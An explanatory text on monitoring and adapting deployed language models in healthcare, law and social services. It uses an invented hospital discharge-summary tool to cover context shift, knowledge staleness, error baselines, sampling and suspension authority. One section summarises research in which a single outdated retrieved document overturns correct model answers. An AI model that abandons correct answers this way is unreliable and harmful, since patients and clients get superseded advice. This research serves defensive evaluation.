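# Monitoring and Adapting Deployed Language Models as Contexts Change in Healthcare, Law and Social Services

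## What can change after a language model is deployed

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text in response to text. Hospitals use language models to write up consultations, law firms use them to search case law, and public agencies use them to explain benefit rules. An organisation normally tests such a tool before using it, and the result describes the tool, its users and the rules as they were at the time. Any of these can change afterwards. Monitoring means measuring again after launch to check whether the tool still serves people as well as the test suggested, and adaptation means correcting it when it does not.

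The running example is an invented hospital that introduces a tool to draft discharge summaries, the documents from which a patient's family doctor learns what happened in hospital, which medicines the patient now takes and what should happen next. The tool produces 4,000 drafts a month, and a hospital doctor corrects and signs each one. Separately, clinicians check a random sample of 200 drafts against the patients' records each month. At launch, 4% of drafts contained a clinically significant error, such as a missing drug or a wrong dose. That makes about 160 faulty drafts a month, of which the clinicians should find about 8 in their sample. The 4% is the hospital's baseline, against which it compares later performance. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists summaries for discharge notes among the tasks that real hospitals give to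 language models.

### The parts of a deployed system

The deployed system consists of the model and its instructions, document store, software and users. The provider supplies the model, and the deployer (here the hospital) puts it to use.

| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, that determine which words the model produces | Provider |
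| Serving layer | Servers, default settings and safety filters through which every request passes | Provider or a cloud host |
| Instructions | Standing text that accompanies every request, such as "list all current medicines" | Deployer or its software vendor |
| Retrieval | Fetches documents, such as guidelines or judgments, and gives them to the model with the question | Deployer, though outside bodies write many of the documents |
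| Connected software | Patient records, forms and templates that feed the model or receive its output | Deployer's IT department and vendors |
| Users | Write the inputs, then accept, correct or ignore the outputs | Deployer, in part, through training and rules |

A deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own servers holds the weights itself. Most deployers instead send requests over a network to the provider, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the provider can alter weights, safety policies and servers while the address the deployer uses stays the same. According to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), a new prompt template, a rebuilt search pipeline or a refreshed document collection on the deployer's side can also alter behaviour with no visible change to the surrounding application's code.

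Changes outside a model's weights can make its answers worse. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default setting for how hard the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and an added instruction to keep replies short. None of the three affected the interface that other companies use to access the same models.

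Nobody can see all these parts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, repeats an earlier warning that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. For example, a hospital can read its own instructions but not its provider's change log, and the provider doesn't know when the hospital redesigns its admission form.

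### Kinds of change

A context shift is a change after launch in the users, inputs, facts, rules, norms or working practices around the system. Statisticians classify these shifts in terms of the input, $X$, and the right answer, $Y$. The scheme comes from work on models that pick one label, such as "disease" or "no disease". A discharge summary has no single right answer, so for a drafting tool $Y$ has to stand for any draft an expert would accept.

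A model's inputs can change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. This is called covariate shift, where $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) give the example of a diagnostic model trained on data from elderly patients and then used on younger ones. News can also change the inputs. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) note that people with few or no symptoms may come in for tests after a celebrity's diagnosis.

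The baseline for measuring changes in inputs is less obvious for language models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares user prompts with those used in instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. A hospital rarely has those training prompts. Kellogg and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that a general language model never learned from the hospital's population. Developers could expect an older clinical model, trained for one task on one population, to decay as the population moved away from the training data. Nobody can assume that a general language model will decay in the same way, or predict where it will behave differently. For a deployer, the launch period is a more practical baseline.

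In concept shift, the correct answer changes while the input stays the same, so $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. This happens when a revised clinical guideline calls for a different diagnosis or treatment for the same findings. In law it can happen overnight. After a higher court overrules a precedent, a research tool gives a wrong answer if it still relies on that precedent, even if the same answer was correct the day before.

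A condition can also become more or less common. This is label shift, a change in $P(Y)$. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data in which a disease was rare and then used during an outbreak. For a drafting tool, label shift means a different mix of records, which can change the error rate by itself. Suppose the hospital's 4% error rate is an average of 8% for patients with a respiratory infection, who make up a fifth of discharges, and 3% for everyone else. If a bad winter doubles the infected share to two fifths, the overall rate rises to 5%, or 200 faulty drafts a month, even though the rate for each group is unchanged.

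Most real events involve more than one type of change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a tool that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it was raising too many false warnings. The pandemic had changed who was in the hospital. Finlayson and colleagues explain that it had also changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, on which the tool depended.

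Norms also change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good, which leads a model trained on older usage to misread the writer's mood. Official vocabulary changes as well. When American psychiatrists created the category of autism spectrum disorder, tools that used the older diagnostic terms needed updating. Norms of fairness can change too. A benefits agency might at first call its letter-writing tool fair if the letters are equally accurate for every language group, and later decide that they must also be equally easy to understand, so that some letters that met the old standard would fail the new one.

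Some shifts come from changes in how information is recorded. Finlayson and colleagues list new note templates, switches to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes, and routine updates to record systems that change what a stored variable means. In the invented hospital, an IT team might move allergies from the free-text admission note to a separate screen. If nobody connects that screen to the drafting tool, the summaries will no longer include allergies, even though the tool processes the text it receives as it did before.

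A provider's update differs from all of these because it changes the system itself while the surroundings stay as they were.

Shifts also vary in speed. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, contrasts the slow rise of life expectancy with the rapid fall in deaths from an infectious disease once vaccination begins. A gradual shift is easier to miss because each month looks much like the one before.

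### Input change, behaviour change and loss of performance

Engineers often use the word "drift" both for these shifts and for their consequences. The habit causes trouble, because evidence of one is weak evidence of the other. In the stricter sense, drift is a change over time in how the system behaves or performs, whatever the cause. The error rate in month $t$ makes the distinctions visible:

$$E_t = \Pr_{x \sim P_t}\left[\, f_t(x) \text{ fails the standard } s_t \,\right]$$

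$P_t$ is the mix of inputs in month $t$, $f_t$ is how the system turns an input into an output, and $s_t$ is the standard that experts apply. Input change is a change in $P_t$, and behaviour change is a change in what $f_t$ produces from the same input. Loss of performance is a rise in $E_t$. Any of these three can occur without the others.

Inputs can change without affecting performance. If the hospital opens a maternity unit and the tool begins to receive records of births for the first time, a statistical comparison with last year's inputs would raise an alarm at once. But if 4% of the new drafts contain a significant error, the same rate as for other patients, performance has not changed and the alarm is false. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an alarm reveals little by itself. In its example, younger customers' page visits suddenly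 drop in an online shop's logs. The cause may be a harmless advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale that has changed young people's habits, or a fault in the shop's data feed. The statistics look the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

Behaviour can change on its own when a provider's update puts medicines before diagnoses and shortens the sentences. Almost every draft differs from the one the old version would have written, and clinicians still find errors in 4%. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a simple measure of such change between versions $t$ and $t+1$:

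$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x) \,\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a human, and $\mathcal{D}$ is in practice a fixed set of test requests. A value above zero marks requests that someone should inspect, but it does not show that anything got worse. The measure also misses differences in content when both versions answer a request. Because most language models choose their words partly at random, the same version can respond differently to the same request. The difference between two versions is therefore informative only when compared with the difference between two runs of one version.

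A model's error rate can stay the same while its behaviour changes in important ways. If an update corrects 40 faulty drafts a month but introduces errors into 40 others, the hospital still has 160 faulty drafts and an error rate of 4%, but different patients are at risk. If the new errors all occur in drafts about kidney patients, a group that was safe at launch is now at risk.

Performance can also fall with no change in inputs or behaviour. Suppose the tool fills in a drug's stopping date when the record lacks one, and a new guideline shortens how long patients should take that drug after heart surgery. The same kinds of patients arrive and the tool writes the same sentences about them, but those sentences are now wrong because $s_t$ has changed. Comparing inputs would not reveal the problem, nor would rerunning old test cases unless somebody had updated the expected answers.

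### Why a fixed model can become wrong

A language model's weights keep the patterns of text that existed before its training ended. Guan and colleagues use the term "knowledge staleness" for the growing mismatch between a model and current medicine, which leads the model to apply outdated diagnostic criteria or miss a new disease such as COVID-19. The weights contain no record that a guideline has lapsed, so the model gives an outdated answer as fluently as a current one.

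Retrieval is partly meant to solve this problem, since a hospital can replace a document far more easily than it can retrain a model. But the document store can have the same problem. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a faulty data pipeline refills a legal tool's index with old case law. If nobody tracks the index's version and refresh date, the tool will cite superseded authorities, even though neither the model nor its instructions have changed.

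Users also change, sometimes because of the tool. Doctors who find that it expands terse notes into good prose may write even terser ones, eventually leaving out information the summary should include. Doctors who have seen a hundred sound drafts may read the next one less closely. More errors would then remain in the signed summaries, even though the drafts' error rate is still 4%. This is one reason to count users as part of the deployed system, whose performance can fall even when the model's does not.

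### What ordinary software monitoring shows

Organisations already monitor their software. O'Reilly's *Monitoring distributed systems*, a chapter on Google's practice, describes common measurements such as counts of requests and errors, processing times and server lifetimes. *The Four Golden Signals* (Willison, 2018) quotes Google's list of what to measure if you can measure only four things: latency (how long a response takes), traffic, errors and saturation (how close the system is to its capacity). A hospital needs these signals to detect outages and overloads.

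A wrong answer can count as an error, but automatic error counts include only failures that a program can recognise, such as a request that never returns. They would miss a discharge summary that omits a blood thinner but arrives on time, in the right format, with a code that reports a completed request. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, observes that invented information passes into other software with no error signal, and that users tend to notice a fall in quality long before monitoring systems detect it. Rao and colleagues separate operational monitoring, which checks whether the service is consistently available, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended.

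Speed and quality can move in opposite directions. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to cut long waits. In the company's tests, the lower setting was significantly faster but slightly less capable, so a chart of response times would have shown an improvement. Quality tests can also miss problems. When server faults degraded the company's models in 2025, its own evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

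At the invented hospital, functionality monitoring means that clinicians check drafts against patients' records. In the bad winter described above, 40 more faulty drafts a month reach doctors' screens, while the charts of speed and error codes stay flat. In the monthly check of 200 drafts, clinicians would find about 10 errors, up from about 8.

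## How much performance falls when contexts change

In the invented hospital, a bad winter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%. Researchers disagree about whether deployers should expect a real language model's performance to decline at all. The answer depends largely on how closely the system was tied to particular patients, users or rules at launch.

### The case against assuming decline

Hospitals expected older clinical models, such as those that predict sepsis, to become less accurate as patient populations changed. These models always fit their training data slightly too closely (overfitting).

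Kellogg and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not carry over to a general language model. Most clinical records probably differ from its training text from the first day, and it can summarise them anyway, so its performance does not depend on a match that a change in the patient mix could break. They expect performance to vary instead with prompts, new knowledge, culture and the setting, often unpredictably. This is one reason they would monitor abilities that tasks share, such as summarising, rather than each task alone.

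The argument removes one reason to expect decline, but it is conceptual and the paper reports no data, so it doesn't show that performance will hold. It also doesn't rule out a kind of overfitting by the deployer, since Kellogg and colleagues think the problem has moved from training to prompts, context and workflow. Suppose the hospital's staff spent weeks adjusting the tool's instructions until they worked well on last spring's admission notes. The instructions would then be fitted to those notes, even though the model was not. A new note template could make the drafts worse for much the same reason that an old sepsis model decays.

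### Four clinical systems after launch

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. None is described as a language model. Two were risk scores based on electronic records, one was a diagnostic aid that used laboratory data and records, and one predicted bad outcomes from features of CT and MR scans. The models and their alert thresholds stayed the same throughout, so any change in performance had to come from their surroundings.

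The study measured two properties. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients, and its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a patient who had the outcome received a higher score than one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. Calibration is agreement between the confidence a system states and how often it is right. If a sepsis score is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients with a stated risk of 20% develop sepsis. One test of calibration fits a line between predicted and observed risk:

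$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{observed risk}) = a + b \cdot \operatorname{logit}(\text{predicted risk})$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and $b$ is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope of 0.7 means the predictions are too extreme. If one patient's predicted odds are ten times another's, the actual odds are about five times as high.

| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC after the first six months | Slope before launch | Slope after the first six months |
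|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic aid | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration drifted in all four. During the first six months, the calibration slopes of the ward and sepsis scores were already down to 0.88 and 0.86, while AUROC had fallen by only 0.01. A hospital that monitored only AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks patients by risk, would have noticed almost nothing, even though its alert thresholds depended on the absolute risks.

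The older kind of model did decline, but changes in the patients, the traditional explanation, accounted for little of the decline. Calibration fell most clearly where inputs such as recent vital signs or laboratory results were missing or late when the score was calculated. When Kopanitsa repeated the analysis leaving out one system at a time, measures of these operational problems accounted for a further 21% to 28% of the variation, compared with 5% to 7% for measures of the patient population.

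The study's findings on missing inputs are the most relevant to language models. A drafting tool gives no probabilities, so it has no calibration slope to compare, but it can't report a laboratory result it never received. Even for risk scores, the evidence covers only four systems in one organisation and shows associations, not causes. A useful score can also look wrong if an alert leads to early treatment that prevents the predicted outcome.

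### Small language models with unfamiliar users

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* provides the most direct evidence that language models perform worse when their users change. Using its LENS testing framework, the paper reports an average loss of 73% across 192 shifts, but this main result is easy to misread.

The researchers took real prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and grouped them by time, type of user (early or late adopters, heavy or light use) and region. They fine-tuned three small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on different slices of the data, producing 81 fine-tuned models. For each shift, they compared two versions of the same small model. One was fine-tuned on prompts unlike those in the test, such as prompts from Tokyo when the test prompts came from California. The other,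 the "oracle", was fine-tuned on matching prompts. Both versions answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer each time, acting as an LLM judge (a language model used to grade another model's outputs).

The 73% is the average share of these head-to-head comparisons that the mismatched model lost, not a 73-point fall in accuracy. A model can give acceptable answers and still lose most comparisons if the other model's answers are slightly better.

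| What differed between training and test prompts | Number of shifts | Mismatched model lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Changes over time, which matter most to a deployer whose users stay the same, had a modest effect that doesn't show in the average. Leaving ties aside, the model with older training data lost a little over half of its comparisons, and tended to lose more as the gap in time grew. The design probably made the measured effect smaller, because the matching model learned from all the months up to the test and so shared much of the same history with the older model.

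The results for user groups and regions are far more lopsided, and somewhat puzzling. An 88-to-1 margin is very wide for models that differ only in which region's English-language prompts they learned from. The size of the shift also doesn't explain why mismatched models lost about twice as often across user groups as across time periods, because the user groups' prompts were more alike. They scored 0.61 on the study's main measure of similarity, where 1 means no difference, while time periods scored 0.54. Repeating the comparison with human graders would be worthwhile before anyone plans around these figures.

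LENS is compatible with Kellogg and colleagues' argument that a general model lacks a population to fit, because fine-tuning gave each of the study's small models one. The study is most relevant to deployers that do the same, such as a benefits agency that fine-tunes a small downloaded model on last year's enquiries from one city, then opens the service to the whole country. The loss rates do not transfer to frontier models, the most capable general models, because the study tested none of them and their developers train them on a much wider range of requests.

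The evidence about users applies to frontier models too, because it doesn't depend on the model. Prompts changed measurably within about a year. In a small sample that the researchers read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer and to include more instructions about format, and heavy users often pasted in templates. A hospital with a frontier model should expect its doctors' requests to change too, although LENS can't be used to estimate how much performance will fall as a result.

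### Outdated medical knowledge

General models can also give outdated answers when the right answer changes. Medicine is a good field for testing this because guideline bodies publish revisions with dates.

An early test used systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a medical question. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 questions on which the Cochrane Collaboration, a publisher of such reviews, had changed its verdict. In 2011, for example, its reviewers lacked the evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children; by 2019 they thought the drugs might help a little. Eight models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing would give it about a third of the time, because there were only three possible verdicts. The result shows that these older models handled the questions badly, but it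 is weak evidence that they had memorised the old answers.

The paper offers a plausible mechanism for memorisation. Older reviews appeared more often than newer ones in one model's public training data because people had had longer to cite and repeat them. A model would therefore be less likely to memorise a new finding, even when it is in the training data.

Stronger models also fall behind on recent changes. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from guidelines that had changed. GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation 15% of the time and GPT-4.1 chose it 17% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Deployers therefore cannot trust a model on everything before that date, because a guideline from a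 year earlier may already be poorly represented.

The opposite error matters when someone must judge old decisions by the rules of their time. When the researchers asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, models were only a quarter to a half as accurate as they were on current guidance. A hospital investigating a 2018 complaint would face this problem even if its model gave current advice well.

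In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested models on cancer staging, the classification of how far a cancer has spread, using 1,992 cases and current standards. GPT-5.4 staged 65% correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 staged 67%. We can't tell from these scores how much of the failure comes from old knowledge, since staging is difficult under any edition of the rules.

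The same paper, whose authors work for a healthcare technology company, shows how a deployer with only an old test could mistake an improvement for harm. After fine-tuning on current guidelines, a small model's accuracy on one common type of lung cancer rose from 45% to 58% under current standards. Its score for that cancer fell from 33% to 23% on an older benchmark whose answers were largely outdated.

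### How far retrieval repairs it

Retrieval is the usual remedy, but simple versions help only a little. Vladika and colleagues gave five models the first abstract that a search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, returned for each question. The models' scores rose by 3 to 16 points on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 100, but all stayed below 43. In Huang and colleagues' tests, basic retrieval raised the small model's score on cancer staging from 57.6% to 59.6%, while fine-tuning raised it to 64.8%. But basic retrieval lowered the model's score on a broader test of clinicians' questions.

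More elaborate search tools had mixed effects. When Guan, Jin and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to systems that search the medical literature, the effect on accuracy on current guidance ranged from a 3-point drop to a 6-point gain. In one failure they examined, the tool found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents that seemed to conflict with it, and the model answered wrongly.

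Models make some errors even when they are given the new evidence and don't have to search for it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations. They gave the models each old recommendation with evidence from the revised guideline, and told them to write the new recommendation. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases, gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6%, and included every important part of the revision in 77.9%. Typical failures were leaving out a condition on who should receive a treatment, or stating a recommendation more strongly than the new guideline supports.

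Two physicians read 300 answers and judged 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those were also clinically incorrect. When the researchers instructed a small model to put the new evidence ahead of the old advice, clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, with no clear gain in completeness. One weakness of the test is that GPT-5 both helped to build it and graded the answers, though it agreed with the physicians on clinical correctness about 90% of the time.

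A document store that still holds the old rule is a greater danger. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, gathered 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They took questions that a model answered correctly without help, then supplied one genuine but outdated document. With no instruction to trust the document, Llama models abandoned 30% of their correct answers and Qwen models 37%. An instruction to follow the document, which many deployers include to stop a model inventing things, raised these figures to 66% and 75%. Greater knowledge did not prevent this. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right.

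When Ahmed and colleagues supplied a current document instead, the open models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials. Their task was easier than those in the other retrieval studies, where results were far worse, because each model received a single document that supported the right answer. The literature-search tools had to find the document among others, and Zeng and colleagues' models had to work every condition into a new recommendation.

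Models changed their answers only slightly when they saw only the dates of the old document and the question. When they also saw the date the old rule had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, and the largest Llama model did so in at least 47. For a deployer, the useful label on an old guideline is therefore "replaced on 1 March" rather than just the year of publication, and somebody has to keep those labels accurate.

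### Which deployments are most exposed

There is no standard rate of decline to plan for. The tests suggest a ranking of which deployments are most exposed to decline, but that ranking comes from separate experiments, not from a comparison of deployments.

Performance can fall most in tools that state rules or recommendations, such as those for treatment advice, benefits guidance and legal research, especially if they answer from the model's weights or from a document store that nobody clears of outdated material. A single ruling can change many legal answers at once. The next most vulnerable are small models fine-tuned on one group of users and conventional risk scores, because both depend on future cases resembling past ones. A general model that only rewrites the record it is given is less vulnerable, provided that the record is complete.

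The hospital's drafting tool mostly belongs in the last group, but it can move into the first when it fills in a drug's missing stopping date, as in the earlier heart surgery example. Suppose 200 of its 4,000 monthly drafts concern heart surgery patients and none of their records gives the date. Once the new guideline shortens the treatment, all 200 drafts become wrong, and the overall error rate rises from 4% to 8.8%. If the hospital supplies the new guideline and removes the old one, and 8.4% of the 200 drafts are still wrong, as in GPT-5.6 Sol's test results, the overall rate is about 4.2%. If doctors always enter the stopping date and the tool only copies it, the tool adds no outdated dates.

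## Deciding what to monitor and setting a baseline

Since there is no standard rate of decline to plan for, each deployer has to decide what to measure, how often, and how bad a result must be before somebody acts. A monitoring plan sets out those decisions before launch.

An organisation without a plan may not find its errors even when it looks for them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, gave its staff two general-purpose chat tools. Staff shared 135 prompts through an internal app, and 79 of them were for clinical work, mostly drafting notes. Inspectors from the VA Office of Inspector General searched the VA's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI (*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, 2026). This is weak evidence of safety, because the VA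 could not tell which records its staff had written with AI, and the reporting form did not list AI as a possible cause.

### Intended use and possible harms

A plan begins with the tool's intended use. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that a hospital's oversight body approve this before launch, along with the eligible patients, the prohibited uses and the data the tool depends on. The hypothetical hospital might define the intended use as "Drafts a discharge summary from the record of this admission, for a doctor to correct and sign." The tool sometimes fills in a drug's missing stopping date. This goes beyond summarising the record, so the hospital has to make a decision it might otherwise never make. It can permit this and check the dates against current guidelines, or prohibit it and instruct the tool to leave the date blank.

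The level of oversight should depend on how staff use a tool, whatever kind of product it is. VA leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine, so they did not apply the safeguards they required for Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes. Those safeguards included testing before launch and continued monitoring. Yet most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared were for tasks similar to the scribe's.

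The plan then lists the harms. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for Google, uses a discharge summary as one of its examples and sorts the risks under accuracy, safety and usefulness. A draft can contain made-up facts, leave out an allergy, or order events so confusingly that the doctor loses time checking it. The paper also recommends testing for likely misuse. At the invented hospital, for example, a doctor might ask the drafting tool whether a patient is fit to go home.

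### Ranking errors and choosing measures

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends rating risks by severity and likelihood. The invented hospital might call an error severe if missing it could seriously harm a patient, significant if it could have a lesser effect on care, and minor otherwise. The hospital's 4% baseline counts severe and significant errors together.

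Ranking errors by frequency alone can set the wrong priorities. The VA Office of Inspector General cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical notes, in which the omission rate was 3.5% and the rate of invented statements was 1.5%. But 44% of the invented statements were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. Major errors were those that could have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

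Total scores can also hide differences. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital graded 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones a doctor had written. Doctors and the model got the same typical total, 14 out of 15, because the model's summaries were less complete but more concise. Yet both reviewers of a summary trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a doctor had written it and in 85.3% when the model had.

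A measure must also fit how people use the tool. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. It ranked patients well enough to pass the usual test, but most patients it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted. The oversight committee discovered this only when it asked how often a flag was correct. For a drafting tool, the equivalent question is how many errors remain after the doctor has signed, so the invented hospital should check some signed summaries as well as drafts.

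The baseline should also measure how well doctors do without the tool. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention. When six doctors wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes. The paper takes this as a sign that the items were unimportant. It could also mean that doctors often miss things that matter, so reviewers should judge how serious an error is separately from how common it is. The invention was a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from the draft deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in.

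Software can easily count edits to AI-written drafts, and Kellogg and colleagues include both the amount of editing and the share of drafts accepted in their list of automatic measures. But light editing can mean either that the drafts are good or that doctors are inattentive. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, describes a pilot of 356 AI-written notes in which staff typically changed 9% of the text, and 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

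Severe errors may be too rare for a monthly rate to be useful. Suppose they occur in 0.5% of the invented hospital's drafts, or 20 a month. A sample of 200 would contain one on average, and none in more than a third of months. The plan should therefore require an investigation of every severe error, whether it comes from the sample or from a staff report. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for odd outputs. They also note that patients are often the first to notice other kinds of harm but rarely know that an AI tool was involved.

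### Building the reference set

The monthly sample shows how the system performs on current patients. A reference set is a fixed set of cases with answers agreed by experts. Because the inputs stay the same, it shows whether the system itself has changed. The invented hospital might choose 150 past admissions. Most would be ordinary, but the hospital would include a larger share of difficult ones than the wards see, such as very long records and patients with kidney disease, so the error rate on this set would not estimate the rate on the wards.

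Each case needs a checklist of facts that a draft must include and mistakes it must avoid. Two clinicians should write the checklist separately, and a third should resolve any differences between the two versions. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more. With that much disagreement, a change of reviewer could look like a change in the tool. Written grading rules help, as does having two reviewers grade some of the same drafts each month. Experts also make mistakes. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a comparison of automated and manual quality reporting in which manual errors explained four of ten disagreements.

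The hospital should keep the test set private, because a model may score well on published cases only because it saw them in training. Each answer also needs a date and a reference to the guideline it is based on, so that staff know which answers to revise when the guideline changes.

### Recording the baseline

If clinicians find 8 faulty drafts among the first 200, the measured error rate is 4%, but the true rate could be somewhat different. The standard error gives the typical size of the gap between a sample's rate and the true one:

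$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{200}} \approx 0.014$$

That is 1.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample, runs from about 2% to 7.7%.

An inaccurate baseline makes every later comparison inaccurate. Suppose the true error rate was 6%, but the hospital recorded 4% and set its alarm by the three-standard-error rule described below. The alarm would sound in about one month in ten even though nothing had changed. If the hospital reviewed 800 drafts over four months and found 32 errors, the interval would narrow to about 2.8% to 5.6%, provided that the system and its patients stayed much the same during that time.

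The baseline record should include this interval, the model version, the instructions, the mix of patients and the grading rules. If the model or the rules change, the hospital may need a new baseline.

### How many drafts to review

Now take 4% as the true rate at launch. A common rule is to act when a month's rate is more than three standard errors above the baseline:

$$\text{limit} = p_0 + 3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

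With 200 reviews, the limit is about 8.2%, so 17 errors would exceed it. The table shows how often different rules would raise an alarm if the error rate stayed at 4%, and how often they would detect a rise to 7%.

| Monthly reviews | Rule | Limit | Errors needed | Chance of an alarm at 4% | Chance of an alarm at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Two standard errors | 6.8% | 14 | 3% | 54% |
| 200 | Three standard errors | 8.2% | 17 | 0.3% | 24% |
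| 800 | Three standard errors | 6.1% | 49 | 0.3% | 85% |

With 200 reviews and the stricter limit, false alarms would be very rare, but the hospital would have only about a one-in-four chance each month of catching a rise to 7%. An alarm would take about four months on average. At 7%, the tool produces 280 faulty drafts a month instead of 160, so doctors would receive about 500 extra faulty drafts before the alarm.

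With 800 reviews a month, the hospital would probably notice in the first month. But if each review takes 15 minutes, 800 reviews take 200 hours of clinicians' time a month, compared with 50 hours for 200 reviews. To save time, the hospital could review 200 drafts routinely and treat 14 errors as a warning that triggers several hundred more reviews. Tests that combine results from several months can also shorten the wait.

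These limits show whether a rise is likely to be due to chance, but not how much harm is acceptable. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want clinicians and developers to set thresholds together according to the clinical risk of each application, with no universal cut-off. A hospital might tolerate an error rate of 7% in appointment letters but not in lists of medicines.

### Review dates, action levels and the power to stop

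Practitioners have not agreed how often to review. Rao and colleagues list the interval as an open question, including whether to review on a schedule or in response to events. The hypothetical hospital can do both, reviewing drafts every month and also after a new model version, a new note template, a revised guideline or the opening of a new ward.

The plan should specify in advance what action will follow each result. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, and temporary suspension when safety is at risk. For the invented hospital, 14 errors could lead to extra reviews and 17 to a formal investigation. A severe error that recurs in several drafts could lead to immediate suspension, regardless of the monthly error rate.

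Somebody must have the authority to suspend the tool. IHI describes organisations that share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Joyce and colleagues recommend that a separate governance team oversee the people who run the tool, preferably with no members in common. This separation matters because the manager who introduced a tool may be slow to admit that it has failed. The invented hospital could give its medical director the power to stop the tool and name a deputy for nights and holidays.

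Stopping use of the model is practical only if staff can still do the work themselves. Kellogg and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose skills they no longer practise, and recommend regular practice without AI. The hospital might have each doctor write a few summaries a month unaided, which would also keep its figures for human performance up to date.

### What to log, and the conflict with privacy

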